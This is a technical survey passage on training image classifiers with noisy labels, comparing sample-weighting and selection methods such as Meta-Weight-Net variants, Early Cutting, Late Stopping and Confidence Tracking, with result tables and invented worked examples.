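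An example's weight tends to rise if its gradient points in a similar direction to the average gradient of the held-out examples, and to fall if it points the other way. If a held-out bird has the correct label and the same logits as the bird from earlier (3, 1 and 0), the dot product of their logit gradients is 0.04 when the training bird is labelled "bird" and −0.23 when it is labelled "dog". The held-out bird therefore pushes the mislabelled bird's weight down. However, the weight network takes only the loss as input, so it also lowers the weights of correctly labelled examples with similar losses.

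### Noisy held-out examples

Clean held-out labels may not be necessary. In *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, Ghosh and Lan (2021) still train the classifier with cross-entropy but replace it with mean absolute error on the held-out examples. They proved that uniform noise in the held-out labels shortens the expected held-out gradient without changing its direction. As in the earlier guarantee for this loss, the contributions of randomly drawn labels cancel. Underfitting is less of a concern because they use mean absolute error to train only a small network with a single input.

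The proof does not cover noise that mislabels examples as one particular class. These wrong labels add their own gradient, which pulls the held-out signal towards that class, much as it distorts validation on noisy labels.

Ghosh and Lan compared the versions using 1,000 held-out examples. In their uniform noise, some replacement labels are right by chance, so a 40% noise rate on CIFAR-10 makes 36% of labels wrong. In the two-class noise, mislabelled examples from each class get the label of one of two other classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

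| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Clean held-out, cross-entropy | Noisy held-out, cross-entropy | Noisy held-out, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform 40% | 68.1 | 90.4 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 60% | 55.1 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 40% | 51.1 | 70.4 | 63.0 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 60% | 30.9 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10, two-class 40% | 70.8 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 85.4 |
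| CIFAR-100, two-class 40% | 43.0 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 57.4 |

Under uniform noise, noisy examples with mean absolute error did as well as clean ones, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, mean absolute error was the weakest of the three learned versions under two-class noise. When all the wrong labels went to a single class, at a rate of 30%, it reached 88.7%, compared with 91.0% for clean held-out examples.

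Ghosh and Lan also measured how well the learned weights separate correct from wrong labels. Their score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no separation. On CIFAR-10 with 20% two-class noise, the version with noisy held-out labels and cross-entropy had an AUC of 0.25 even at its best point in training, meaning it usually gave wrong labels the higher weight. Yet its test accuracy was 90.7%, slightly above the 90.3% of the version with clean held-out labels, whose AUC was 0.95.

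The weights can hardly explain that accuracy. The order may not have mattered because the weights were nearly equal. Part of the advantage over ordinary training may come from the training schedule, since Ghosh and Lan copied the results for ordinary training from an earlier paper and used a lower learning rate for their own runs.

With mean absolute error, the AUC was above 0.96 in most settings, but accuracy was similar to that of the other versions. Ghosh and Lan found that most of the weights in this version lay within a narrow range. A weight function therefore has to rank the examples well and spread their weights widely enough.

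### Three phases of learned weights

Learned weights can also down-weight examples very strongly. In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and colleagues analysed a scheme that gives every training example its own adjustable weight, starting at one half. In the first phase, alignment, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled ones fall to 0. In the other two phases, described earlier, the mislabelled examples stay at 0 for a while and can then regain weight.

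Each change in weight depends on the product of three quantities: the network's error on the training example, its error on a trusted example, and the similarity between the two examples' gradients. At the start, the network predicts zero for every example, so the errors depend only on the labels. The product then raises the training example's weight if a similar trusted example has the same label, and lowers it if the labels differ.

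The alignment phase lasts 1 + 1/(m × b × γ) steps, where m is the number of trusted examples, b is the product of the step sizes for the weights and the classifier, and γ is the minimum strength of the similarity. With m = 100, b = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the phase takes 11 steps. In this theory, b controls how fast the weights reach 0 and 1 but does not change those end points, so the scheme ends up removing examples instead of partly down-weighting them.

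The result relies on the strong assumption that examples of the same class always have positive similarity and examples of different classes always have negative similarity. A weaker version allows a constant offset in the similarities. Hard clean examples that resemble another class violate both versions, and the scheme could set their weights to 0 as well. The analysis also suggests that users should stop updating the weights once the loss on the trusted examples is close to zero, because later updates are no longer reliable.

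### Three learnable numbers

Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, reduce the learned weight function to three numbers, α, β and δ. Let p be the probability of the labelled class and h the highest probability of any class. The weight is

1/(1 + e^(h − αp)) + 1/(1 + e^(βp − h)) + exp[−(δp − h)²/2].

The three terms are meant to respond mainly to easy, hard and moderately difficult examples, respectively. After each training batch, the method adjusts α, β and δ with one gradient step on a held-out batch, whose labels may be noisy, while keeping α ≥ δ ≥ β ≥ 1. This adds one forward and one backward pass and needs no second network.

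The formula allows only weak down-weighting. If the network confidently predicts a different class from the label, p is close to 0 and h is close to 1, so the weight is about 0.27 + 0.73 + 0.61 = 1.61. The learned numbers have no effect here because each one multiplies p. If the network confidently predicts the labelled class, the weight is at most 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, which is only 1.6 times as large. With cross-entropy, the example whose label differs from the prediction therefore still has by far the larger gradient after weighting.

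The updates also do not test whether a weighting improves the classifier. Meta-Weight-Net makes a trial update and measures the result, whereas LiLAW lowers the weighted loss on the held-out batch, which it can do by shrinking the weights. Raising α always increases the weight, so every step pushes α down. Raising β always reduces the weight, so the loss pushes β up. The held-out labels affect the size of these changes but not their direction.

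Moturu and colleagues nevertheless report consistent improvements on general and medical images, especially at high noise rates. Given the formula, these gains probably don't come from giving wrong labels almost no weight. Moturu and colleagues also use the individual terms to choose images to inspect, which requires a good ranking but not a wide spread of weights.

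## Wrong labels that the network learns early

Margin-based weights only work if wrong labels have low margins for much of training. But the network learns to predict some wrong labels within a few epochs, giving them a positive margin, because the image resembles the wrong class. An aeroplane photographed against the sea, for example, may be labelled "ship". Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied these mislabelled easy examples in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*.

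They decide what counts as early using the learning time from Late Stopping, an earlier method by Yuan and colleagues. An example's learning time is the first epoch at which the network has predicted the given label twice in a row, whether or not the label is correct. In terms of margins, it is the first epoch t for which the margins at t − 1 and t are both positive. When they select training data, they require three epochs in a row. There is no fixed cut-off between early and late, so the number of mislabelled easy examples in a dataset depends on the cut-off chosen.

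### Early-learned wrong labels do more harm

Yuan and colleagues tested whether it matters when a network learns a wrong label. They used CIFAR-10 with 40% image-dependent noise, which makes some pictures more likely to be mislabelled than others:

1. They trained a network on all 50,000 images and recorded the learning times.
2. They sorted the 20,000 mislabelled images by learning time and split them into five groups of 4,000.
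3. They added each group separately to the 30,000 correctly labelled images. This gave five training sets, each with a noise rate of about 12%.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on each set.

Test accuracy was lowest for the network trained with the earliest-learned group of wrong labels, and higher with the later groups. CIFAR-100 gave similar results. The noise rate was the same in all five sets, so it cannot explain the difference. A method that halves the noise rate may therefore help less than it seems to if the wrong labels it leaves are the ones the network learns early.

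They also estimated the harm done by individual examples with influence functions, which approximate how the loss on clean held-out data would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. A positive score means that the loss would rise. The first 4,000 wrong labels that the network learned had a mean score of 4.96, compared with 3.01 for the last 4,000. The first 4,000 correct labels had a mean of −2.22. By this estimate, it takes more than two correct labels learned early to offset one wrong label learned early.

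The likely reason is that the network has to memorise the wrong labels it learns late, but can fit the ones it learns early using features that many images share. For example, if an aeroplane over the sea is labelled "ship", the network can fit that label using the water, so it also mistakes other aeroplanes over water for ships.

The concentration of errors may also explain part of the difference. The early-learned group probably contains many errors of the same kind, such as aeroplanes labelled "ship", and concentrated errors do more harm than scattered ones at the same noise rate. Giving each group the same mix of class pairs would have separated the two explanations.

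In a second test, Yuan and colleagues trained a network on only the 30,000 correctly labelled images and then added one group of wrong labels. This network also learned the early group much faster than the later ones. The early group is therefore easier to learn even after the network has been trained on correct labels, and not only in the first few epochs.

### Closer to the wrong class

Yuan and colleagues then looked at the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the last layer. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% image-dependent noise and, at epoch 10, compared each mislabelled picture's distance to the centres of two classes:

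r = distance to the centre of the given class / distance to the centre of the true class.

If r is below 1, the picture lies closer to the class it was wrongly given.

| | Median r | Share with r below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled easy examples | 0.830 | 53.8% |
| Other mislabelled examples | 3.923 | 5.4% |

This comparison is partly circular. The last layer computes its logits from these same features, so pictures that the network classifies as ships will tend to lie near the other ships. The pictures are better evidence of the cause. One mislabelled easy example in CIFAR-10 is an aeroplane with a large area of sea behind it, labelled "ship". Another, in CIFAR-100, has a mostly orange background and is labelled "orange". In both, a simple feature such as colour supports the wrong label, and networks learn simple features first.

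### How an early margin protects a wrong label

If the weight depends on past margins, a wrong label with a positive early margin can protect itself. The numbers in this example are invented. Two aeroplanes have the label "ship". In epoch 1, the one over the sea has a margin of 0.5, while an ordinary one has a margin of −0.5. In each epoch, training on the example's own label raises its margin by the example's weight, and training on correctly labelled aeroplanes lowers it by 0.6. The weight depends on A, the average margin so far:

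w = 1 / (1 + e^(−2A)).

The last column shows the margin that the aeroplane over the sea would have if its weight were 0 throughout.

| Epoch | Over the sea: margin | Average | Weight | Ordinary: margin | Weight | Over the sea, weight 0: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | −0.50 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.76 | −0.83 | 0.21 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.78 | −1.22 | 0.15 | −0.7 |
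| 4 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.81 | −1.67 | 0.11 | −1.3 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.84 | −2.16 | 0.07 | −1.9 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 0.91 | 0.86 | −2.69 | 0.05 | −2.5 |

The aeroplane over the sea starts with a weight of 0.73, which is more than the opposing 0.6, so its margin rises. This raises its average margin, which raises its weight, so the margin rises faster in the next epoch. By epoch 6, its average margin is similar to that of a correctly labelled picture. The same feedback works as intended for the ordinary aeroplane, whose weight falls to 0.05.

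The last column shows that the other aeroplanes would have revealed the error after one epoch. The margin stays positive only because the network keeps training on the wrong label. Equal weights of 1 would have raised the margin even faster, by 0.4 per epoch, so the weighting fails to protect the network from this picture but does not make the picture more harmful than in ordinary training.

A schedule that favours early epochs, such as HMW's cosine schedule, makes the problem worse when the network later changes its prediction. Suppose the aeroplane over the sea scores 0.78 while the network predicts "ship" and 0.04 once it predicts "aeroplane". The clear bird in the earlier HMW example had these scores with its right and wrong labels, respectively.

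| Network predicts "ship" during | Final weight, plain average | Final weight, cosine schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of training | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| First half of training | 0.41 | 0.62 |

This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which the schedule halved the weight of a wrong label that the network memorised late. The schedule therefore helps if the network learns most of the harmful labels late, and does damage if it learns most of them early.

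MARVEL is less exposed to this problem because it does not use any margins from the warm-up. If the network has started to predict "aeroplane" by the end of the warm-up and keeps doing so, MARVEL removes the picture. If the margin is still positive, the picture keeps its full weight.

### Early Cutting

Early Cutting, the remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, uses a later state of the network to re-examine the examples that it learned first. It removes examples instead of weighting them:

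1. Train a network on the noisy data, record the learning times, and keep the examples with the shortest ones. The method has three rounds, and the share kept in each is set so that the total removed matches the noise rate. At 40% noise, each round keeps the cube root of 0.6, or about 84%.
2. Among the examples kept, pick out the two thirds that the network learned first.
3. Go to the epoch at which the network begins to overfit. With the network in that state, compute three numbers for each of these examples: its loss, the network's confidence (the highest probability it gives any class), and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels.
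4. Drop the examples that are in the top 10% for loss, the top 20% for confidence and the bottom 20% for gradient size.
5. Start the next round with the remaining examples. After the third round, train a new network on what is left.

High loss and high confidence together mean a strongly negative margin. If the network gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.95 and "ship" 0.03, the label "ship" has a loss of 3.5 and a margin of ln(0.03/0.95) = −3.5. The first two criteria therefore select examples whose margin was positive early and is now far below zero. The third criterion, a small gradient, is meant to avoid selecting hard clean examples. When the gradient is small, slight changes to the picture would hardly change the loss, so the mismatch between the network's prediction and the label is stable.

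Some of the dropped examples will have correct labels. Yuan and colleagues argue that losing them does little harm, because the examples that a network learns first are plentiful and resemble one another.

In an ablation, apparently on CIFAR-10 with 40% image-dependent noise, test accuracy was 83.1% without Early Cutting and 84.6% with it. Leaving out the confidence or the gradient criterion lowered accuracy by about half a point. Leaving out the loss criterion lowered it to 82.4%, which is worse than not using Early Cutting. This makes sense, because high confidence and a small gradient are also typical of easy, correctly labelled examples, which differ from suspicious ones in that the network agrees with their labels.

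### What the later check removes

Yuan and colleagues compared selection by learning time with and without Early Cutting. They kept 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images at a noise rate of 40%. In their experiments, asymmetric noise changes labels to similar classes, while pair-flip noise gives all mislabelled images from a class the label of one other class.

| Noise, 40% | Accuracy without Early Cutting | With | Noise rate of kept images, without | With | Extra images removed | Of these, mislabelled |
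|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 89.4 | 89.7 | 4.6% | 4.9% | 98 | 55 |
| Asymmetric | 84.3 | 84.9 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 191 | 182 |
| Pair-flip | 84.7 | 85.9 | 10.2% | 9.5% | 161 | 74 |
| Image-dependent | 83.1 | 84.3 | 12.5% | 12.1% | 300 | 274 |

More than 90% of the extra images removed were mislabelled under image-dependent and asymmetric noise, compared with only about half under symmetric and pair-flip noise. Accuracy rose in all four cases although the noise rate hardly changed, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the removed examples were especially harmful.

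That reading is plausible for image-dependent noise, but removing more wrong labels didn't always bring a larger gain. Removing 74 wrong labels under pair-flip noise brought a gain of 1.2 points, while removing 182 under asymmetric noise brought 0.6. These seem to be single runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

The check also misses most of the wrong labels that got through the first selection. Under image-dependent noise, more than 3,000 of the kept images had wrong labels, and the check removed 274. The check can only catch a wrong label if the network has stopped predicting that label by the time overfitting begins. In the invented example, the aeroplane over the sea would pass because its margin never turns negative.

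### Results on CIFAR, WebVision and ImageNet

For the main comparison, Yuan and colleagues ran all three rounds and reran the competing methods themselves. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Late Stopping | Best competitor | Early Cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 82.6 | 88.3 | 91.1 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10, image-dependent 40% | 82.8 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 90.8 |
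| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 51.8 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-100, image-dependent 40% | 51.6 | 61.7 | 67.3 | 69.9 |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | 80.0 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100N | 54.5 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 66.5 |
| WebVision, 50 classes | 67.3 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| ImageNet, symmetric 40% | 68.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

Early Cutting came first in every comparison, and its largest lead was eight points, on the human labels of CIFAR-100N. Removing mislabelled easy examples is unlikely to account for all of that lead, since it added about a point at most in the direct comparison on CIFAR-10. The full method also trains two networks that learn from each other's predictions, and averages their parameters over time. If the competitors ran without these additions, much of the lead may come from them. On CIFAR-100 with artificial noise, Early Cutting's largest gain over Late Stopping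 was 8.2 points, under image-dependent noise. The gain under symmetric noise was nearly as large, at 7.3 points, although mislabelled easy examples should be much rarer there.

Yuan and colleagues also report that accuracy changed by less than one per cent when they varied the three thresholds between a quarter and four times their usual values. They ran this test with symmetric noise, where the check had removed only 98 images on CIFAR-10, so the result is of little help in setting the thresholds when mislabelled easy examples are common.

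On CIFAR-100, the check itself took only about 0.1 of the 15 hours of training. Most of the time went into the repeated rounds of selection. A version with a single round took nine hours and scored 69.5% instead of 69.9%. One drawback is that the user has to know the noise rate to decide how many examples to keep.

### Early margins or late ones

In a summary of their work, Yuan and colleagues say that relying on early learning to select clean data is a flawed strategy. Yet their method, Early Cutting, begins by keeping the examples that the network learns first. A later check then changes that selection by a few hundred images.

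Early margins are arguably the best single signal on average. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) points out that a network's early predictions are right even for some mislabelled examples, so they can be used to correct the labels. *MisDetect* (Deng, Chai and colleagues, 2024) detected wrong labels from early losses and outperformed ten other methods on 15 datasets. In the tests of HMW, the cosine schedule improved on a plain average every time.

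But those HMW tests used symmetric and asymmetric noise, neither of which depends on the individual image. When Yuan and colleagues reran MisDetect on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, it scored 1.6 points below Early Cutting under symmetric noise and 5.0 points below under image-dependent noise. One would expect this if early losses miss the mislabelled easy examples.

Late margins have the opposite weakness, because they are all positive once the network has fitted every label. The network may then classify new images very well, but its margins on the training examples are useless for finding errors. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) found that large, deep image networks reached their best test performance after fitting all the noisy labels, and that stopping early brought no visible benefit. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* found the opposite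 for a two-layer network. Early Cutting largely avoids the problem with late margins by using the network at the start of overfitting.

One could also compute late margins only on examples that the network was not trained on, by splitting the data into parts and training one network without each part. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found that this did not consistently improve detection. The most reliable method in their benchmark averages each class's predicted probability over all epochs, takes logarithms, and computes the margin from the results:

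margin = ln(average probability of the labelled class) − ln(highest average probability of another class).

Averaging probabilities limits the influence of any one epoch. In a two-class network, margins of −4 and −10 correspond to probabilities of 0.018 and 0.00005 for the labelled class, which have almost the same effect on the average. AUM averages the margins themselves, so the margin of −10 counts two and a half times as much as the margin of −4. No method was best in every setting, and the ranking changed with the type of noise and the length of training.

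*Exponentiated Gradient Reweighting for Robust Training Under Label Noise and Beyond* (2021) starts with small updates to the weights, builds up to full strength over the first 20 epochs, and then reduces the strength by 5% per epoch. Unlike the cosine schedule, this gives the first epochs the least influence. It should help with wrong labels that the network predicts for only a few epochs. However, *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* notes that it is unclear in advance which epochs are the most informative, and therefore adds up its measurements over the whole run with equal weight.

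### Noise that produces these examples

Mislabelled easy examples are rare under symmetric noise, because a picture only occasionally receives the label of the class it resembles. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 look like ships. With 40% symmetric noise, 100 × 0.4/9 ≈ 4 of them get the label "ship". If human annotators mistake half of them for ships, the number is 50, although the noise rate for aeroplanes as a whole may be far below 40%. Asymmetric noise between similar classes falls between these two cases. Consistent with this order, Early Cutting removed 55 wrong labels under symmetric noise, 182 under asymmetric noise and 274 under image-dependent noise.

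The most extreme case is a whole subgroup with the same wrong label. In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) divided the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 into flying and landed ones and labelled every landed one "automobile". Only 2.7% of all labels were wrong, but the network learned them at the very start of training. No landed aeroplane kept its correct label, so the gradients from similar pictures reinforced the wrong one.

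No choice of epoch can solve this. If 80% of aeroplanes on the ground are labelled "automobile" and the rest are labelled correctly, a calibrated network gives the wrong label a margin of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4 and the correct one a margin of −1.4. Margin-based weighting then gives the wrong labels high weight and the correct labels low weight, and Early Cutting would find no disagreement on the mislabelled images.

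When a network learns wrong labels, its features can still distinguish the true classes even if its logits do not. Bai and colleagues grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones and gave images from one subgroup of each the label of the next class, so that whales were labelled as fish. At 20% noise, the network's best test accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 72.3% under symmetric noise. When they kept the features fixed and retrained only the last layer on clean labels, accuracy rose to 81.7%, compared with 73.4% under symmetric noise.

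Bai and colleagues also found that the features separated mislabelled from correctly labelled pictures better at epoch 100 than at epoch 10. Their method, NoiseCluster, therefore trains the network for a long time and then clusters the features within each labelled class. It treats the largest cluster as correct and relabels each of the others as the class whose examples lie nearest. This can fail if the errors form the largest cluster, but it doesn't require the network's prediction to differ from the label.

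Real datasets can contain many errors that networks reproduce. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that a manual review of scanned documents found 11.8% of the test labels to be wrong. Confident learning, a standard detection method that uses a model's predictions on examples it has not seen, found less than a quarter of these errors. Of the eleven models used with the method, the most accurate found the fewest errors, 10.5%. In the "letter" category, where 30.7% of the labels were wrong, the method found about one error in eight. Its default settings may flag too few labels, but systematic labelling errors would produce the same result, since a more accurate model also learns the annotators' habits more accurately.

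## Correct labels that the network learns late

Mislabelled easy examples get too much weight because their margins are high early in training. By contrast, hard examples with correct labels start with low margins, so a margin-based method can give them too little weight before the network has learned them.

Suppose a photograph of an ostrich has the correct label "bird", but the ostrich's long legs make the network predict "deer". Its margin starts at −0.5, and training on other pictures lowers it by 0.6 per epoch because most long-legged animals in the dataset are deer. The aeroplane mislabelled "ship" in the earlier example had the same starting margin and the same decrease, so the ostrich also reaches a margin of −2.69 and a weight of 0.05 by epoch 6. If every example had a weight of 1, the ostrich's margin would have risen by 0.4 per epoch and turned positive in epoch 3. The weighting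 therefore stops the network from learning this correct label, as well as from memorising the aeroplane's wrong one.

Discarding such examples lowers accuracy even when there are almost no wrong labels to remove. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the original CIFAR-10 labels. Ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 94.5%. Selecting examples by their loss, which usually helps against label noise, lowered it to 92.9%.

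### Why one margin is not enough

Lin and Bradic expect easy examples to have large margins at the start of the apex phase, difficult ones to have small positive margins, and mislabelled ones to have even smaller or negative margins. This order holds only if the network already classifies the difficult examples correctly. If it still misclassifies a difficult example such as the ostrich, that example's margin is negative too.

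Other measurements from a single point in training have the same weakness. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* compares two pictures of harmless moles, one labelled correctly and one labelled "melanoma". The network's uncertainty about the two was too similar to show which label was wrong. According to *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026), ambiguous and mislabelled examples can both have a high EL2N, which is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label.

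Hard examples with correct labels are a bigger problem for margin-based reweighting when the noise rate is low. Suppose that 10% of correctly labelled examples are hard, and that their margins are as low as those of mislabelled examples. At a noise rate of 40%, 100 examples include 40 mislabelled and 6 hard clean ones, so 13% of the low-margin examples have correct labels. At a noise rate of 5%, there are 5 mislabelled and 9.5 hard clean examples, so the share is about two thirds. No cut-off or weight function based on margin alone can separate examples with the same margin, so a method needs other information, such as how the predictions change during training.

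### Confidence Tracking

Pan and colleagues noticed that the network's confidence in the correct class, even when still low, usually rises faster than its confidence in any other class. For a hard picture of a dog, the probability of "dog" rises slowly, but faster than that of "cat". For a cat labelled "dog", both probabilities may rise, but that of "cat" rises faster.

Their explanation builds on Chatterjee's idea of coherent gradients. A training step raises the network's confidence that a picture belongs to a class if the step's gradient is similar to the one the picture would produce if labelled with that class. Early in training, the correctly labelled examples dominate the overall gradient. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N, Pan and colleagues found that the overall gradient was at first most similar to the gradients for the true classes, for both correctly labelled and mislabelled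 pictures. Later it was most similar to the gradients for the wrong labels. The explanation assumes that the correct label is more common than any wrong one.

Their method, Confidence Tracking, looks for this pattern in the following way:

1. After each epoch, compute the gap between the probability of the labelled class and that of each other class. With ten classes, every example has nine series of gaps.
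2. For each series, compare every pair of epochs. Let S be the number of pairs in which the gap is larger in the later epoch, minus the number in which it is smaller.
3. Convert S into a standard score. For n epochs and a positive S, this is Z = (S − 1) / √[n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18]. If S is negative, the numerator is S + 1.
4. Keep the example if the smallest of its Z scores is above 2.33, which corresponds to a significance level of 1%.

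Steps 2 and 3 are the Mann–Kendall test, a standard test for trends. It uses only the order of the values, so an extreme value in one epoch has little effect. After 30 epochs there are 435 pairs of epochs, and the gap must be larger in the later epoch in at least 284 of them.

The table shows two invented pictures labelled "dog", in a task with the classes dog, cat and frog.

| Picture and gap | Epoch 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Z |
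|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard dog, dog − cat | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.16 | −0.24 | 2.63 |
| Hard dog, dog − frog | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 2.63 |
| Mislabelled cat, dog − cat | −0.21 | −0.22 | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −2.63 |
| Mislabelled cat, dog − frog | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 2.63 |

The network predicts "cat" for both pictures in all six epochs, and the average gap between dog and cat is the same for both. Confidence Tracking selects the picture of the dog because both of its gaps rise, but not the picture of the cat, because its gap between dog and cat falls.

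The significance level is only nominal, because the test assumes that the values are independent if there is no trend, whereas a network's predictions in successive epochs are closely related. In practice the level hardly matters, as Pan and colleagues got similar accuracy with 5% and 10%.

Confidence Tracking supplements another selection method. After 30 warm-up epochs, an example gets a weight of 1 if either method selects it and 0 otherwise, and the selection changes every epoch. Confidence Tracking can therefore keep hard clean examples that the other method rejects, but it cannot remove wrong labels that the other method selects. It can also add wrong labels, since a mislabelled easy example may pass its test if the network's confidence in the wrong class rises fastest.

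### Results of Confidence Tracking

Pan and colleagues combined it with selection by loss and with a version of AUM that re-ranks the examples after every epoch and keeps a share of them based on the noise rate. This version reached 86.2% on the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N, compared with 80.7% for a single round of AUM removal. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

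| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Loss | Loss + tracking | AUM | AUM + tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 77.4 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 83.8 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 88.2 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | 77.9 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 86.2 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 46.8 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 45.7 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 61.3 | 63.8 |
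| CIFAR-100N | 52.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 62.1 |

Under symmetric noise, tracking adds only 0.1 points to AUM. Randomly mislabelled pictures have little in common, so the network learns them much later than most hard clean ones, and the average margin already separates the two fairly well. Under asymmetric noise, the wrong labels reinforce one another and the network learns them sooner, so tracking the trend can add more.

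Tracking helps because it keeps more correct labels. On CIFAR-100, averaged over four kinds of noise, selection by loss kept 69.3% of the correct labels without tracking and 82.4% with it, with no notable loss of precision. For AUM, the share rose only from 84.1% to 85.6%. On the original CIFAR-10 labels, tracking raised the accuracy of selection by loss from 92.9% to 93.5%, still a percentage point below training on all the data.

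The gains were small on web data. Pan and colleagues added tracking to four stronger methods, including DivideMix, and trained them on Food-101N, a set of about 310,000 food photographs with roughly 20% wrong labels. Tracking raised accuracy by 0.05 to 0.23 points. For models trained on the 50-class part of WebVision, it raised accuracy on ImageNet pictures by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

### Late Stopping

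Late Stopping, the 2023 method by Yuan and colleagues, also uses the history of predictions, but it waits for the network to learn an example instead of looking for a trend. It begins with the whole dataset at full weight, so hard clean examples have time to be learned:

1. Train a new network on the current training set. When it has predicted an example's label for several epochs in a row, put the example on a list.
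2. Stop when the list contains all but a few per cent of the training set, and remove the examples that are not on it.
3. Repeat with a new network until the share removed matches the noise rate, which the user has to know.

The network overfits in every round, but that does no lasting harm because the next round starts from scratch.

Yuan and colleagues ranked 45,000 training images, 40% of which had wrong labels, by learning time and by loss. The table shows what percentage of the images at the suspicious end of each ranking were mislabelled.

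| Dataset and noise, 40% | 5,000 highest losses | 5,000 learned last | 15,000 highest losses | 15,000 learned last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 91.5 | 99.9 | 75.7 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10, image-dependent | 77.3 | 99.3 | 60.3 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 84.7 | 98.9 | 68.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100, image-dependent | 42.6 | 91.8 | 45.9 | 78.2 |

On CIFAR-100 with image-dependent noise, a high loss was almost useless for picking images, since picking them at random would give 40%. An average over many epochs, such as AUM, would have been harder to beat.

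The table also shows why the method removes only a few images per round. The last 5,000 are nearly all mislabelled, but the last 15,000 include thousands of correctly labelled images under image-dependent noise. The 27,000 CIFAR-100 images left after all the rounds included 23,979 with correct labels. Me-Momentum, an earlier method for keeping hard clean examples, kept 20,779. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N, the method reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for Me-Momentum and 77.7% for cross-entropy. The repeated rounds took 9.5 hours on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.3 hours for a standard method that selects examples by loss.

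Yuan and colleagues also looked at the mislabelled images that Late Stopping kept by mistake. Correcting the labels moved these images later in the learning order, from an average position of about 22,300 to about 28,500. The same image can therefore be a mislabelled easy example with its wrong label and a hard clean example with its correct one. Early Cutting later addressed the mislabelled easy examples.

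Neither method can recover every hard clean example. If a picture shares no useful features with others of its class, the network has to memorise it whether the label is right or wrong. The network's confidence in the label then rises late, and the picture's learning time is long. A few similar pictures with the same label can be enough for the network to learn it earlier, so examples from the rarest subgroups are the most likely to be lost.

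### Methods that give hard examples more weight

Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers give more weight to examples with low margins. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced a loss for object detectors that check around 100,000 locations per image. Nearly all of these locations are easy background, and together their small losses can outweigh those from the few locations that contain an object. Focal loss therefore multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the labelled class. With γ = 2, which worked best, this divides the loss by 100 at p = 0.9 but by at most four when p is 0.5 or less.

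The derivation used earlier for other losses gives the weight function of focal loss:

w = (1 − p)^γ × (1 − p − γp ln p).

The table applies it to the bird with logits 3, 1 and 0.

| Loss | Weight if labelled "bird" | Weight if labelled "dog" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.132 | 0.101 | 0.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.156 | 0.886 | 5.7 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.011 | 1.084 | 100 |

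Focal loss gives a hard picture the weight it needs if the label is correct, but if the label is wrong, it makes the error about 18 times as influential, relative to a correct label, as cross-entropy does. Lin and colleagues, who proposed focal loss, say that it does the opposite of a robust loss.

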